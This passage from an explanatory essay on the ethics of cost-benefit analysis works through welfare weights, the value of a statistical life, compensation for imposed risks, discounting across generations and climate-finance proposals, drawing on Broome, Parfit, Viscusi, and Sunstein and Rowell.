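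The uncertainty is a reason to publish results for several powers. It does not favour the unweighted sum, which also assumes a particular power, 0. Viscusi accepts that money usually matters less to people as they get richer, so on his own view 0 is probably further from the truth than 1.

His final, political objection is that economists can estimate costs and benefits but have no special expertise in deciding whether steelworkers or dairy farmers deserve preference. He thinks official weights should reflect society's actual preferences, and finds no evidence that the current ones do. At a weight of 0.027, it would be worth taking a dollar from a millionaire to give a median household three cents, and American tax law is far less redistributive than that. Viscusi predicted in 2023 that a Republican or centrist Democratic administration would abolish the weights, as the Trump administration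 soon did.

Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* argues instead that many federal agencies could use weights, and that weights would correct a bias against people on lower incomes. Supporters can also answer the political objection by pointing out that if officials have no authority to decide that a poor household's dollar counts for more, they also have no authority to decide that it counts the same. American agencies have never applied the unweighted sum consistently anyway. When they value reductions in the risk of death, they use the same figure for rich and poor, although richer people would pay more. Viscusi has long defended this practice, which he describes as a substantial premium for poorer groups.

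He also has evidence that cost-benefit analysis can help disadvantaged people without income weights. With James Hamilton, he studied 150 hazardous waste sites in the American Superfund clean-up programme. They found that choosing sites by a cost-benefit test would have cost less than the agency's existing practice and protected people better, with minorities gaining most. Many minority residents lived in densely populated areas near the worst sites, and the test counted everyone at risk, whereas politics and media attention had influenced the official choices. Although the comparison is with a poorly run programme and the test used the uniform value for deaths, the study shows that an imperfect cost-benefit test can be fairer than no test.

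### Who pays for the benefit

In 2018 the legal scholar Zachary Liscow argued that unweighted analysis is biased towards the rich, using examples such as roads, parks and policing. Choi disputes this, arguing that critics look at who benefits from a project and forget who pays for it.

Suppose a park costs 80 and is worth 80 to a rich household and 20 to a poor one. If taxes take 72 from the rich household and 8 from the poor one, the poor household has the larger net gain, 12 compared with 8, even though the rich one gets most of the benefit. Choi thinks something like this is common in federal spending, because income tax falls mainly on people with high incomes. He is less confident about local parks, since property taxes may be flat or even regressive near the top.

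Choi's point is a fair correction to anyone who weights benefits but ignores taxes. An analyst who weights both will reach the same conclusion about the park as Choi, because both households gain. The point therefore supports a complete weighted analysis as much as an unweighted one.

The source of funds also does not settle where to put the park. If the taxes are the same wherever it goes, they cancel out of the comparison, and the unweighted sum will favour the neighbourhood whose residents can pay more. Choi could say that rich taxpayers have a claim to the park because they have paid for most of it, but that is an argument about fairness and does not come from the sum. Regulations are a further difficulty because they often involve no public spending. If a factory passes the cost of a new filter on to its customers, the burden depends on who buys its products, not on the income tax.

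Choi also objects that the critics draw an arbitrary line between biased and unbiased policies, and that removing the bias would lead to odd results. For instance, giving the poor an advantage in the burden of proof could make a legal rule neutral between rich and poor, but many people would oppose this even if they supported higher taxes on the rich. The objection shows that a weight suited to valuing roads may be out of place in a courtroom, where people expect equal treatment, but not that the unweighted sum is the right measure for roads.

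### The sum as one input

Much of this dispute matters less if net benefit is only one of several considerations in a decision. The Treasury takes this view in *The Green Book*. Officials may use net benefits for an initial ranking of options for meeting the same objective, but a single figure is not enough to judge value for money. They must not reject a proposal merely because its benefits are less than some fixed multiple of its costs. A proposal whose measured costs exceed its measured benefits may still be worthwhile if it has important benefits that cannot be valued in money.

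Viscusi similarly recommends that agencies calculate an unweighted total, report the effects on different income groups in a standard format, and leave any preference between the groups to politicians. This resembles Kaldor's division of labour, but it also requires the economist to give politicians the information they need to judge distribution.

On this view, a positive net benefit shows only that the measured gains exceed the measured losses in money, not that society is better off. This is useful when choosing between two bypass routes that affect similar people. The danger is that officials will still treat the figure as decisive, because it is often the only one they have. Viscusi cites several reviews that found that American regulatory analyses commonly neglect distribution.

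Someone who overrides the total for distributional reasons is also applying unstated weights. Viscusi suggests inferring these weights from past government decisions and using them as a guide to society's preferences. Weights inferred this way might be more legitimate than a formula in a footnote, but if officials made most of those decisions by following unweighted totals, the weights would mainly reflect that habit.

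An analyst can show politicians the judgement they face without making it for them. *The Green Book* already requires switching values, which show how far an uncertain figure would have to change before the preferred option stopped being worthwhile. Analysts can calculate the same thing for welfare weights. The fence brings the owner 120 and costs the tenants 100, so it is worthwhile only if a unit of money matters less than 1.2 times as much to a tenant as to the owner. A minister who knows that the owner is a hundred times richer can still approve the fence, but only by accepting that money matters less than 1.2 times as much to the tenants.

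## Deaths and other losses that money cannot make good

A payment of 10 would fully compensate each tenant for the landowner's fence, but there may be no sum that would compensate someone killed by a project. *Trying to Value a Life* (Broome, 1978) considers a victim who dies immediately and cannot leave money to anyone. No finite sum compensates this victim, who would have no use for the money. Under the Kaldor test, the loss is therefore infinite, and no gain to other people can exceed it.

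Governments build roads and tunnels knowing that some people will probably die as a result, and few people think all these projects are mistakes. Economists avoided the problem by valuing the risk of death instead of the death itself, an approach that Broome traces to E. J. Mishan.

Suppose a project will kill exactly one of 100,000 people, and nobody knows which. Each would accept $100 to bear a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, for a total of $10 million. If the project is worth $12 million to those who gain, they could pay everyone at risk and keep $2 million, so it passes the compensation test. Now suppose someone discovers that the victim will be Adam. The project would kill him in either case, but now the other 99,999 people need no compensation and Adam will not accept any sum, so the project fails the test.

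### The value of a statistical life

The $10 million in this example is what economists call the value of a statistical life:

value of a statistical life = payment for a small change in risk ÷ size of the change = $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million.

The life is "statistical" because the calculation concerns one expected death in a group, not the death of a particular person. The British economist Michael Jones-Lee developed the first formal theory of the measure, according to *Michael Jones-Lee and the value of statistical life, health and safety* (Loomes and Sugden, 2022). Researchers estimate the value from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs, or from surveys.

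Survey answers can be erratic. In the early 1980s, Jones-Lee and colleagues asked a national sample in Britain what they would pay for safety features in a car. One feature cut the driver's yearly risk of death from 10 in 100,000 to 5, and another cut it only to 8. About a third of the sample offered the same nonzero amount for both. The larger reduction therefore implied a value of £1.21 million per life and the smaller one £2.21 million, while a question about local taxes implied only £280,000. The transport department settled on £500,000, which Loomes and Sugden attribute partly to cautious judgement by civil servants.

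Even a reliable figure would apply only to small risks. Linnerooth (1982), in *Murdering Statistical Lives*, explains why with a model in which people value both being alive and what they can buy. Suppose that these are together worth $10 million to a person who is otherwise sure to survive. Each extra dollar is worth the same while the person lives and nothing afterwards. The payment C that makes up for a risk p then satisfies

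(1 − p) × ($10 million + C) = $10 million, so C = $10 million × p ÷ (1 − p).

The table applies this formula to groups of different sizes, in each of which exactly one person will die.

| People at risk | Risk to each | Payment each requires | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $10.0 million |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | $101,000 | $10.1 million |
| 10 | 1 in 10 | $1.1 million | $11.1 million |
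| 5 | 1 in 5 | $2.5 million | $12.5 million |
| 2 | 1 in 2 | $10 million | $20 million |
| 1 | Certain | No finite sum | No finite sum |

The project worth $12 million passes if ten people share the risk and fails if five do, although one person dies either way. People who are more likely to die are less likely to live to spend the money, so they require disproportionately more of it. Broome's *How to value a person's life* (2022) compares money used in this way to a measuring rod that keeps changing length.

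The loss of wellbeing, by contrast, is finite and the same in every row. Broome was not claiming that life is infinitely valuable, and he drew an analogy with a compensation test that uses roses instead of money. Perhaps no number of roses would make up for a day of rain, but nobody would conclude that a dry day has infinite value.

Jones-Lee (1979) replied in *Trying to value a life* that most people care about their families, so money they can bequeath has some value to them. This may make the required payment finite, but it can still be enormous. *Probabilistic Value of Life vs. Deterministic Value of Time* (Feldman 1997) considers someone who cares about heirs and whose statistical life is worth $5 million. This person would want $67.5 million added to the estate to be indifferent between living and dying. The textbook chapter *Life and Death Choices* describes a project that will kill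 five people and has a net benefit of $25 million while nobody knows who they are. Once their names are known, each requires $11 million, so even finite compensation turns the net benefit into a net loss of $25 million.

### Prospects and outcomes

Defenders of the statistical method reply that a project should be judged by the chances people face beforehand. Suppose those who gain actually pay $110 to each of the 100,000 people at risk. They all prefer the risk with the money to having neither, so a government that blocked the project would override a bargain everyone wanted. James Buchanan and Roger Faith argued in 1979 that the only test of whether one project is Pareto-superior to another is the "expressed or revealed unanimity" of those affected. Usher (1985), in *The Value of Life for Decision Making in the Public Sector*, quotes them and agrees.

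Linnerooth cites a similar argument about medical care. In 1975, Milton Weinstein and colleagues proposed that people should decide whether a dialysis unit is worth its cost before any of them knows who will need it. A patient with failing kidneys would give almost anything for treatment, but when healthy might have preferred to spend the money on other care.

Broome answers that the government knows something that the people at risk do not take into account. It knows that somebody will die, and that this person, whoever it is, would refuse the $110 if he knew. He gives several cases in which relying on people's ignorance seems wrong:

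- A computer has put the victims' names in a sealed box. The project would fail if anyone opened the box, but it passes because nobody does.
- A government wants to close the only clinic that treats a fatal disease. It already has the test results that show who is ill, but it has not told the patients, so they will accept small sums for the risk.
- One project will kill a known person and another will kill a thousand unknown people. The statistical method favours the second.
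- People ignore a risk of 1 in 10 million and ask nothing for bearing it. A country of 50 million could then kill five people at random and count the cost as zero.

A defender who relies on consent can reject the first two projects, because people have not validly consented if the government withheld information from them or refused to look at it. In the original example, the government has no such information to withhold. Whether anyone could remove the ignorance affects whether people were treated fairly when they agreed, though Broome thinks it can hardly matter, since particular people will die in any case.

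Jones-Lee had a different answer to inconsistencies like the one in the third case. He pointed out that public policies usually change each person's risk only slightly. The table supports him, since the total rises by only 1 per cent when the risk increases from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. Where consistency still conflicts with people's own attitudes to risk, he thought a democratic government should respect those attitudes. This answer is less persuasive when a policy concentrates danger on a few people, such as the workers at one plant.

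The defender could also point out that the government often does not know that anyone will die. If the 100,000 risks were independent, there would be a 37 per cent chance of no deaths, in which case everyone would end up with $110 and no harm. But a government that approves many such projects can be almost certain that some of them will kill people.

The meaning of compensation supports Broome. Compensating people means making good their losses, and nobody can make good Adam's loss once he is dead. Judged by outcomes, no payment could turn the project into a Pareto improvement, so premise 1 of the argument from the Pareto criterion is false here. Someone who judges by prospects can still say that Adam accepted a fair gamble and lost, like Posner's buyer of a losing lottery ticket. That is a good reason if Adam did accept the gamble, but then his consent justifies the project. If the payment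 is only hypothetical, he received nothing for the risk and never agreed to it.

Broome concludes that a compensation test can show that a project is good, provided the losers are paid, but can never show that one is bad. A project that harms some people may still be better on balance, and we have to weigh the harm against the benefits to find out.

*Life and Death Choices* shows that adding up utilities, which requires interpersonal comparisons, gives the same answer before and after the victim is known. In its example, a project gives $15,000 to each of 100 people and causes one extra death. Before the victim is known, each person would require $10,000 to accept the added risk, so the project passes the compensation test. Afterwards, the victim alone would require $11 million, so the project fails. Total utility rises from 12,649 to 13,676 in both cases.

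In *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon* (2024), Broome accepts those comparisons and argues that saving an unknown person is worth as much as saving a known one. Fairness may favour spreading a danger over many people instead of leaving one person to face it, but he treats that as a separate consideration. He rejects the official position that agencies value only risks and not lives, because a risk of death is bad only to the extent that death is bad.

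For small risks, the dispute makes less difference in practice. Linnerooth thinks that even a utilitarian can measure lost wellbeing by what people pay for small changes in risk, but not by what they pay when death is likely. The figure is then evidence of how bad a death is, and using it doesn't require assuming that anyone could compensate the victim. The figure also needs adjusting for income. When a 1995 report for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change made the value of a statistical life proportional to national income, the governments of poor countries protested that this made one American life worth about twenty Indian lives.

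### Accepted and imposed risks

A construction worker can refuse a dangerous job that offers extra pay, and one who accepts it keeps the money if nothing goes wrong. A family living downwind of a factory may have no choice about the risk and receive nothing for it. If the worker and each member of the family would accept $100 for the same added risk, the compensation test counts that risk as a $100 loss to each of them.

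Analysts often use figures from the first kind of case to value the second. In *Cost–Benefit Analysis*, Hansson (2010) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency valued deaths from arsenic in drinking water using studies of what male workers earned for risking fatal accidents. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling pointed out that the agency could have looked at what people pay for bottled water. Hansson suggests that it may be right to spend more protecting people from risks they cannot avoid than from those they can avoid cheaply.

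People who choose a risk may also mind it less than others. Feldman remarks that some climbers pay $60,000 to attempt Everest, which he believes carries a 20 per cent chance of death. The usual formula would put the value of their lives at minus $300,000. Dangerous jobs are much less extreme, but they also attract people who will take the risk for relatively little money.

An imposed risk takes safety away, but surveys usually measure what people would pay for more safety rather than what they would accept for less. In Jones-Lee's theory, the two amounts are nearly equal for small changes. But in a survey he published in 1976, the median respondent would pay £200 for an extra year of life expectancy and wanted £500 to give one up. Only 31 people answered, most of them academics, so the exact gap means little. If such a gap is typical, though, analysts who use willingness to pay undervalue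 the harm to the family near the factory.

Paying people the right sum does not mean that they have consented. If the factory's owner put $100 through each neighbour's door without asking, the neighbours would have been compensated without consenting, like the owner of the stolen car in Coleman's example. Linnerooth similarly distinguishes taking away someone's chance of survival from failing to improve it. A value of a statistical life is therefore easier to defend when a government is choosing between a crash barrier and a lifeboat than when it is deciding whether to let a company poison a river.

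### People who would accept no sum

Some people would not give up a home, a sacred place or a liberty for any amount of money. The legal scholar Gary Lawson, quoted in Klein's *Department of "Duh"* (2010), argued that if even one person "sincerely cannot be bought", no change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. Strictly, such a person blocks only the changes that affect what he refuses to sell. But Lawson also has in mind someone who would accept no amount of money for a loss of other people's autonomy. Almost any law restricts somebody's autonomy, so if the test is taken literally, that person blocks nearly every change.

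Some refusals should not be taken literally. In a later British study, Jones-Lee and his colleagues asked people to imagine an injury from which they would recover fully in one to three years. A treatment could cure them quickly, but might kill them. According to Loomes and Sugden, three quarters of respondents would accept no risk of death to avoid the injury. Yet most people cross busy roads for much smaller benefits. Some respondents may have found tiny probabilities hard to imagine, or may have disliked the question. But an analyst cannot assume that these reasons explain every refusal, because a religious community may know exactly what it would lose if a pipeline ran through its burial ground.

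If the community's refusal counts in full, the community has a veto. A veto is a reasonable way to protect some things, and constitutions protect certain liberties even against large majorities. But those protections do not depend on anyone's price, since they also cover people who would have sold their liberty for a small sum. A veto based on price would reward people for claiming that no sum could compensate them. It would also add to the Kaldor test's bias towards the status quo, because a patient who will die unless the government builds a hospital has no corresponding power to insist on it.

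A government could instead cap each claim. Suppose the pipeline is worth $3 million to its users, the community makes a single claim, and no claim can count for more than $1 million. The pipeline then passes with $2 million to spare. But no division of the $3 million would leave the community as well off as before, so the pipeline is still not a potential Pareto improvement. The cap is a judgement about how much the community's loss should count against other people's gains. Survey researchers similarly use trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme answers.

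The remaining option is to count what the community would pay to stop the pipeline, as the Hicks test does. This figure is always finite, but if the community could raise only $20,000, any pipeline worth more than that would pass the test.

The tests give worse results when a life is at stake, because the outcome can depend on whether people know who will die. Suppose a project worth $8 million will kill one of 100,000 people, each of whom would pay $100 to prevent it. Together they could offer $10 million, so the project fails the Hicks test. If everyone learns that Adam is the victim, and nobody else will contribute, he can offer only what he has, say $500,000, and the project passes. In *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Hammitt and Treich (2007) prove more generally that better information about who will bear an added risk makes a project look worse under the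 measure corresponding to the Kaldor test and better under the one corresponding to the Hicks test. Total expected wellbeing does not change.

None of these options makes up for the community's loss, but the planners may be able to avoid causing it. If a detour around the burial ground would cost $500,000, they can decide, without putting a price on the graves, whether the pipeline's users should pay for it.

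## Compensation across generations

A pipeline or a waste dump may do most of its damage to people who are not yet born. Nobody can pay them today or ask what compensation they would accept, but the living can set money aside for them. Public policy also affects which people are born, which raises separate difficulties, so this section assumes for now that the same people will exist whatever anyone chooses.

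### A fund for later victims

Imagine a waste dump that saves the living $100,000 and will do $1 million of damage in 100 years, both in today's prices. If the living can invest at 3 per cent a year after inflation, the sum they need to set aside is

$1,000,000 ÷ 1.03^100 ≈ $52,000.

They could pay for all the damage and still be $48,000 better off, so the dump passes the Kaldor test.

Analysts make the same calculation whenever they discount. They divide a cost or benefit that occurs t years from now by (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate. If r is the return on a real investment, a positive discounted total means that the people who gain now could compensate those who lose later. The table shows how much someone must invest today to have $1 million when the damage occurs.

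| Years until the damage | Return of 1% | Return of 3% | Return of 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $820,000 | $554,000 | $258,000 |
| 50 | $608,000 | $228,000 | $34,000 |
| 100 | $370,000 | $52,000 | $1,150 |
| 200 | $137,000 | $2,700 | $1.33 |

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 calls for American agencies to report results at discount rates of both 3 and 7 per cent, as Sunstein and Rowell (2007) note in *On Discounting Regulatory Benefits*. The present value of damage a century away is about 45 times smaller at the higher rate than at the lower one.

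### Parfit's reply

In *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), Parfit considers a policy that may cause genetic deformities. He supposes that some large sum would adequately compensate each affected child. A government that intended to pay would have to set aside almost the whole sum now for a child born next year, but much less for a child born in twenty years, because it could invest the money until then.

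Parfit accepts that this gives the government one reason to be less concerned now about the later deformity, but only because compensation for it is cheaper to arrange, not because the deformity matters less. He then supposes that the government will not pay, perhaps because nobody will be able to tell which deformities the policy caused. In that case the reason for being less concerned disappears, even though the government could have arranged compensation cheaply.

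If the compensation k is $1 million and the return is 3 per cent, the government needs to invest about $971,000 now for the child born next year and $554,000 for the child born in twenty years. Each child would then receive $1 million. If the government does not pay compensation, neither sum is spent, and both children have the same deformity and no money. Parfit warns that an analyst who has already built the fund into a discount rate can easily miss this and go on treating the later deformity as less important.

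Tyler Cowen and Parfit repeated the argument in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). They said it might be relevant that "it would be cheaper now to ensure compensation", but according to Sunstein and Rowell they also thought it a mistake to assume that people will reinvest their benefits instead of consuming them. Some benefits cannot be reinvested at all. Parfit's 1983 example was an airport that would destroy beautiful countryside. People who enjoy the view next year cannot invest their enjoyment, so the return on investments is no reason to give later visitors' enjoyment less weight.

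Anyone who approves the dump without a fund again relies on premise 4, that the outcome without payment is no worse than the outcome with it. The landowner at least kept exactly as much money as the tenants went without, whereas here the living keep $52,000 and the victims a century later go without $1 million.

Parfit mentions other possible reasons to give the later loss less weight, such as that a distant harm may be less likely to happen and that its victims may be richer than we are, but he wants analysts to judge each reason on its merits. Doing so can change the verdict on the dump. If incomes grow by 2 per cent a year, people in 100 years will be about 7.2 times as rich as we are. If wellbeing varies with the logarithm of income, their loss of $1 million will matter as much as a loss of about $138,000 today. This is more than the $100,000 that the dump saves, so the dump does more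 harm than good, even though discounting at 3 per cent gives it a positive net benefit. The allowance for wealth applies only if the people living near the dump share in the growth.

### Comparing a project with an investment

Defenders of discounting reply that a government will help later people less than it could if it ignores the return on investments. Page (1982), in *Intergenerational Justice as Opportunity*, illustrates their case before criticising it. In his example, a government can spend $100,000 either on a safety programme that saves two lives this year or on safety features at a nuclear plant that will save four lives in thirty years. If the date of a death makes no difference, spending on the plant looks like the better choice.

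But the government could spend half the money on the safety programme now, saving one life, and invest the other half at 7 per cent. In thirty years the investment will have grown to about $381,000. If a safety programme still saves two lives for every $100,000 then, this will be enough to save slightly more than seven. Compared with improving the plant, this plan saves one more life now and at least three more later.

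Samida and Weisbach argue in *Paretian Intergenerational Discounting* (2007) that a project meant to help later people should do at least as well for them as investing its cost would. On their view, a government that wants to be fairer to later people should leave them more in total, but still choose the projects with the highest return. Their argument draws on the theory of taxation and resembles Hylland and Zeckhauser's case for leaving redistribution to taxes.

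Sunstein and Rowell point out that dividing today's resources equally between generations would not make them equally well off. In an example they quote, two generations fifty years apart share 100 units. If the earlier generation takes about 80 and invests the other 20 for the later one at 3 per cent, the two end up with roughly equal amounts. If each were allotted 50, the later generation's share would grow to about 219.

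This is a good argument about how to spend money that a government has already committed to later people, but it does not show that the government may cancel a project and keep the money. In Page's example, the combined plan is better for the later generation only if somebody invests the second $50,000, leaves it alone for thirty years and then spends it on safety. If the present generation spends it on itself, the later generation loses the four lives that the safer plant would have saved. Page adds that a plan can be efficient even if it leaves later people starving, as long as nobody could help them without making the present generation worse off.

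### Separating the rate from the obligation

Sunstein and Rowell accept discounting but reject the conclusion that a project with a positive discounted total is fair to later people. They imagine a town, Presentville, whose 100,000 residents each gain $60 from an activity that pollutes. In a century the town, by then called Futureville, will have a million residents, and the pollution will expose each of them to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, so about 100 of them will die.

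The pollution is worth $6 million to Presentville. If analysts value each death at $8 million and do not discount, the pollution costs Futureville $800 million. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, the cost is about $922,000, or $9,220 for each death, and the pollution passes the compensation test. (Sunstein and Rowell give $581 for each death, which is the figure for 10 per cent, but the pollution passes at either rate.) At 3 per cent, the cost is about $41.6 million and the pollution fails. The result changes at roughly 5 per cent.

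Each resident of Presentville could put $9.22 into a fund earning 7 per cent and still keep more than $50. The fund would eventually pay each resident of Futureville $800 for bearing the risk. But if Presentville's residents spend their gains, Futureville's residents bear the deaths and receive no money. Sunstein and Rowell compare this with a rich town that pollutes a poor neighbour without compensating it, in a state they call Kaldorhicksiana.

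Sunstein and Rowell nevertheless think that refusing to discount is a crude way to protect later people. One reason comes from a 1983 argument by Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin. Suppose a programme costs $1 million and saves ten lives, and an agency discounts the cost but not the lives. By waiting a year, the agency can save ten lives with only $971,000 set aside today. Next year it will have the same reason to wait, so it will never begin. Refusing to discount can also discourage investments that would make later people richer. They conclude that a government should discount money as usual and work out separately what it owes to later generations.

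Parfit could agree with most of this. He does not deny that invested money grows, and he counts that as relevant if someone actually invests it for later victims. The disagreement is about whether an analyst can safely express the point as a discount rate. Sunstein and Rowell's advice works only if somebody carries out its second half, and a published net benefit does not show whether anyone has.

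The legal scholar Douglas Kysar objects that economists hide a moral choice when they appeal to transfers that the living could make. One such choice is who starts with which rights. As in the quarry case, the verdict can depend on whether Futureville has a right to clean air or Presentville has a right to pollute, and the return on investment cannot determine which of them has the right.

Sunstein and Rowell find the same problem in the idea of a bargain between generations. If the living could threaten to use up every resource and leave their successors destitute, later people would accept almost any terms. Ruling out that threat requires a view of what the living owe their successors, which is what the bargain was supposed to determine. One possibility is Rawls's view that people who did not know which generation they belonged to would choose a principle of saving for all generations.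 Such a principle might require less than full compensation when the victims will be rich and the people paying are poor, and more than full compensation when later people would be poor even without the pollution.

### Keeping a fund for a century

A fund for the victims of the dump would have to last through about three generations of people who had not agreed to it and could spend the money themselves. The economist Robert Lind, quoted by Sunstein and Rowell, thought such transfers were virtually impossible in practice, partly because nobody can make the generations in between keep the commitment.

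If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a government will empty the fund for some other purpose, the chance that it lasts 100 years is only about 37 per cent. The living could keep the expected payment at $1 million by putting in $142,000 instead of $52,000. But the victims would still have a nearly two-in-three chance of receiving nothing, and the people who had promised to pay them would be dead by then. At $142,000, the fund would also cost more than the dump saves.

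The fund may also earn less than expected. At 2 per cent instead of 3, the $52,000 grows to about $377,000, little more than a third of what the victims need. If the government creates the fund with money that families would otherwise have invested for their children, it makes later people no richer as a whole, although it may change who receives the money.

Some provisions for later people are harder to spend than a bank balance. Kenneth Arrow, also cited by Sunstein and Rowell, considered investments that intervening generations could not plunder, or would gain little by plundering. A sealed waste site is a better example than a financial fund, because nobody can recover the money spent on sealing it. This is a reason to prevent damage directly, even when a fund appears cheaper.

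The problem is more basic for climate change because, as Sunstein and Rowell observe, nobody plans to invest the discounted sum for the victims. Many victims will be poor people in India and Africa. If rich countries invest the money they save by not cutting emissions, it will probably go to other people. Sunstein and Rowell suggest combining emissions cuts with a dedicated fund for those most at risk, which would help the worst-affected countries adapt.

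### What money can replace

Even a fund that paid out in full might not make up for the loss. Page imagines borrowing a friend's house for a month. Most guests would replace the food they had eaten, mow the lawn and leave the house much as they found it. An economist might suggest leaving the lawn uncut, the sheets dirty and enough money for the friend to deal with them or buy something else. Although the money gives the friend more choice, Page thinks the ordinary guest better understands what is owed, which is to "leave intact physically what is not yours to run down".

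The two approaches hardly differ for sheets and lawns, because the friend can buy what is missing. They differ more when a generation uses up something its successors cannot buy back, such as a species or a stable climate. Page argues that the living should keep the resource base "essentially intact" and apply ordinary discounting only within that limit.

Applied strictly, this rule would forbid some exchanges that later people would welcome. Sunstein and Rowell ask whether it would be wrong to sacrifice a remote island if this directly gave everyone who came later a longer and healthier life. Most of those people would probably prefer the longer lives. But the living have to guess what later people would prefer, and they benefit from guessing that their successors will not mind. Broome (2018), in *Efficiency and Future Generations*, gives the example of a forester choosing between oaks and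 redwoods that nobody will fell for centuries. Each owner plants for the price the next owner is likely to pay, so the choice depends on a chain of expectations rather than on what the eventual buyers want.

Health is different again, because money may improve one person's health without restoring another's. In Page's example, under the plan with the investment, a safety programme saves seven people, but four others die because the plant was not improved. More people live, but nobody has compensated the four who die. A government can avoid this if the people who bear the added risk also share in the benefit. Sunstein and Rowell describe a measure that imposes a 1 in 100,000 risk of death on 10 million people and removes a 1 in 1,000 risk from 800 million, including the same 10 million. Each of the 10 million is safer overall, so no one has to convert a health risk into money.

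### Payment from later people to earlier ones

The living may refuse to pay for cleaner air that will mainly benefit later generations. Those generations might gladly pay them to act, and Broome explains two ways in which they can, even though they are not yet born.

The simpler way to arrange compensation is for the living to change what they leave behind. Suppose a country spends 100 on insulation and windmills instead of on roads. At a return of 3 per cent, the roads would have been worth 243 to people in thirty years. If the reduction in climate damage is worth 300 to them, they gain 57. The living lose nothing because they consume as much as before, and their successors in effect pay for the cleaner atmosphere by inheriting fewer roads.

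The other way relies on overlapping lives. Suppose P is old today, Q is young today, and R will be young when Q is old. P spends 100 on cutting emissions and will die before the benefit arrives.

| Person | Today | In thirty years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Spends 100 on cutting emissions, receives goods worth 100 from Q | | No loss |
| Q | Gives P goods worth 100 | Receives goods worth 243 from R | As well off as after investing 100 at 3% |
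| R | | Gains 300 from the better climate, gives Q 243 | Gains 57 |

R has paid for P's efforts although the two never meet. R could also pay Q a little more, and Q could pay P a little more, so that all three gained. Broome notes that with more people in the chain, payment can pass back through many generations. At each step, real goods must pass between two people who are alive at the same time.

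Public debt is a practical way to do this. A government borrows from people like Q and uses the money to compensate people like P. Decades later, it taxes people like R to repay the loan.

These payments rely on the same arithmetic as the fund, in reverse. At 3 per cent, a cut in emissions that costs the living $52,000 must prevent at least $1 million of damage in 100 years, or the later people who pay for it will lose. Climate policy without sacrifice therefore covers only cuts that do better than other investments. Foley (2007) argues in *The economic fundamentals of global warming* that such cuts are available because emitters do not pay for the damage they do. He says people think controlling global warming must be costly because they wrongly assume that the world already invests efficiently.

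Foley and Broome hold that emitting freely fails the Hicks test, since the people harmed by the emissions could pay the emitters enough to stop. But neither is satisfied with a payment that is only possible. A carbon price set at the full cost of the damage can remove the inefficiency even if nobody compensates the people who pay it. Broome points out that some of these people would then be worse off, and that only additional transfers can make the change a Pareto improvement.

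In *A World Climate Bank*, Broome and Foley (2016) propose an international institution to organise those transfers. It would support very long-term borrowing, so that countries could shift investment from fossil fuels to cleaner energy while compensating people now alive who would lose from the change. In *Why Not a Carbon Tax?*, Broome includes the owners and workers of fossil fuel companies among those to compensate. He thinks many countries have no carbon tax because such groups oppose it, and that governments will have to pay them in full to overcome their opposition.

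Lawlor (2016), in *The Absurdity of Economists' Sacrifice-free Solutions to Climate Change*, replies that the proposal depends on questionable assumptions and could harm both present and future generations. Later people could be harmed if the living borrowed the money, compensated themselves generously and then cut emissions by less than they had promised. Their successors would then inherit the debt as well as the climate damage. Lenders also face a risk, because the generation due to repay the loan may refuse on the grounds that it never agreed to it.

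Ensuring that no generation loses is also easier than ensuring that no person does. Taxpayers in one country may repay the debt while farmers in another get most of the benefit from a cooler climate. Those taxpayers could be worse off even if R's generation gains a lot in total. To prevent this, the bank would need future transfers between countries as well as transfers between generations, and the people who arranged the loans would no longer be there to make the transfers between countries.

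### Paying the polluter

If everything worked as Broome hopes, the victims of pollution would pay the polluters to stop. The tenants in the earlier example would be in a similar position if they paid the landowner not to fence off the pasture. They might prefer paying to losing the pasture, but they could still complain that the owner had no right to charge them.

Broome accepts this criticism. He holds that people who emit greenhouse gases unjustly harm those who suffer from climate change, and that a Pareto improvement does not correct the injustice. The improvement starts from the position the polluters have created and leaves none of them worse off than they were there. It also does little about the very unequal distribution of the world's wealth. Broome cites cost-benefit analyses by Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus, which found that the best response to climate change would require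 a sacrifice from the present generation.

Whether the living have wronged their successors depends partly on how one describes a cut in emissions. The economist Thomas Schelling compared it to foreign aid, and doubted that rich countries would give much to people who will probably be richer than the poor are today. Sunstein and Rowell answer that the living are causing the danger, not just failing to relieve it. If someone planted a bomb that would explode in two centuries, nobody would call removing it foreign aid. The bomb comparison overstates the case because people who burn coal do not intend harm, but they do now know the likely effects. If it is still the closer comparison, a payment from the victims for cutting emissions looks more like a ransom than a fair price.

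Broome recommends the Pareto improvement anyway. The living have had decades to make sacrifices for later people and have shown that they are unwilling, whereas a policy that requires no sacrifice appeals to their own interests. He thinks insisting on the best response would make "the best the enemy of the good". His argument is persuasive if the choice is between paying polluters to stop and letting them continue. It is less persuasive if offering payment weakens the will to do more, since companies that expect compensation for closing a coal mine have a reason to keep it open until they are paid.

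## People whose existence depends on the choice

The example of the fund for victims of the waste dump rests on the assumption that the same people would be living nearby in a century whether or not anyone built the dump, which is almost certainly false. Even a small saving changes what people buy, where they work and when they conceive their children. A child conceived at a different time grows from a different sperm and egg, and is a different person. A choice can therefore change which people will later exist, and this is called the non-identity effect.

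### Depletion and conservation

Parfit describes a community that must choose whether to deplete or conserve resources. If it depletes them, the quality of life will be slightly higher for two centuries and may then be much lower, though life will still be well worth living. Parfit thinks that nobody alive by then would have existed under conservation, which undercuts the obvious objection that depletion is bad for those people. The two policies would lead people to marry different partners, and even the same couples would have children at different times. A miners' strike in 1974 closed British television an hour early, and he thinks this alone affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. He also asks how many of us would have been born if nobody had invented railways.

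The people who inherit the depleted world cannot complain that the community made them worse off, because they would never have lived if it had conserved the resources.

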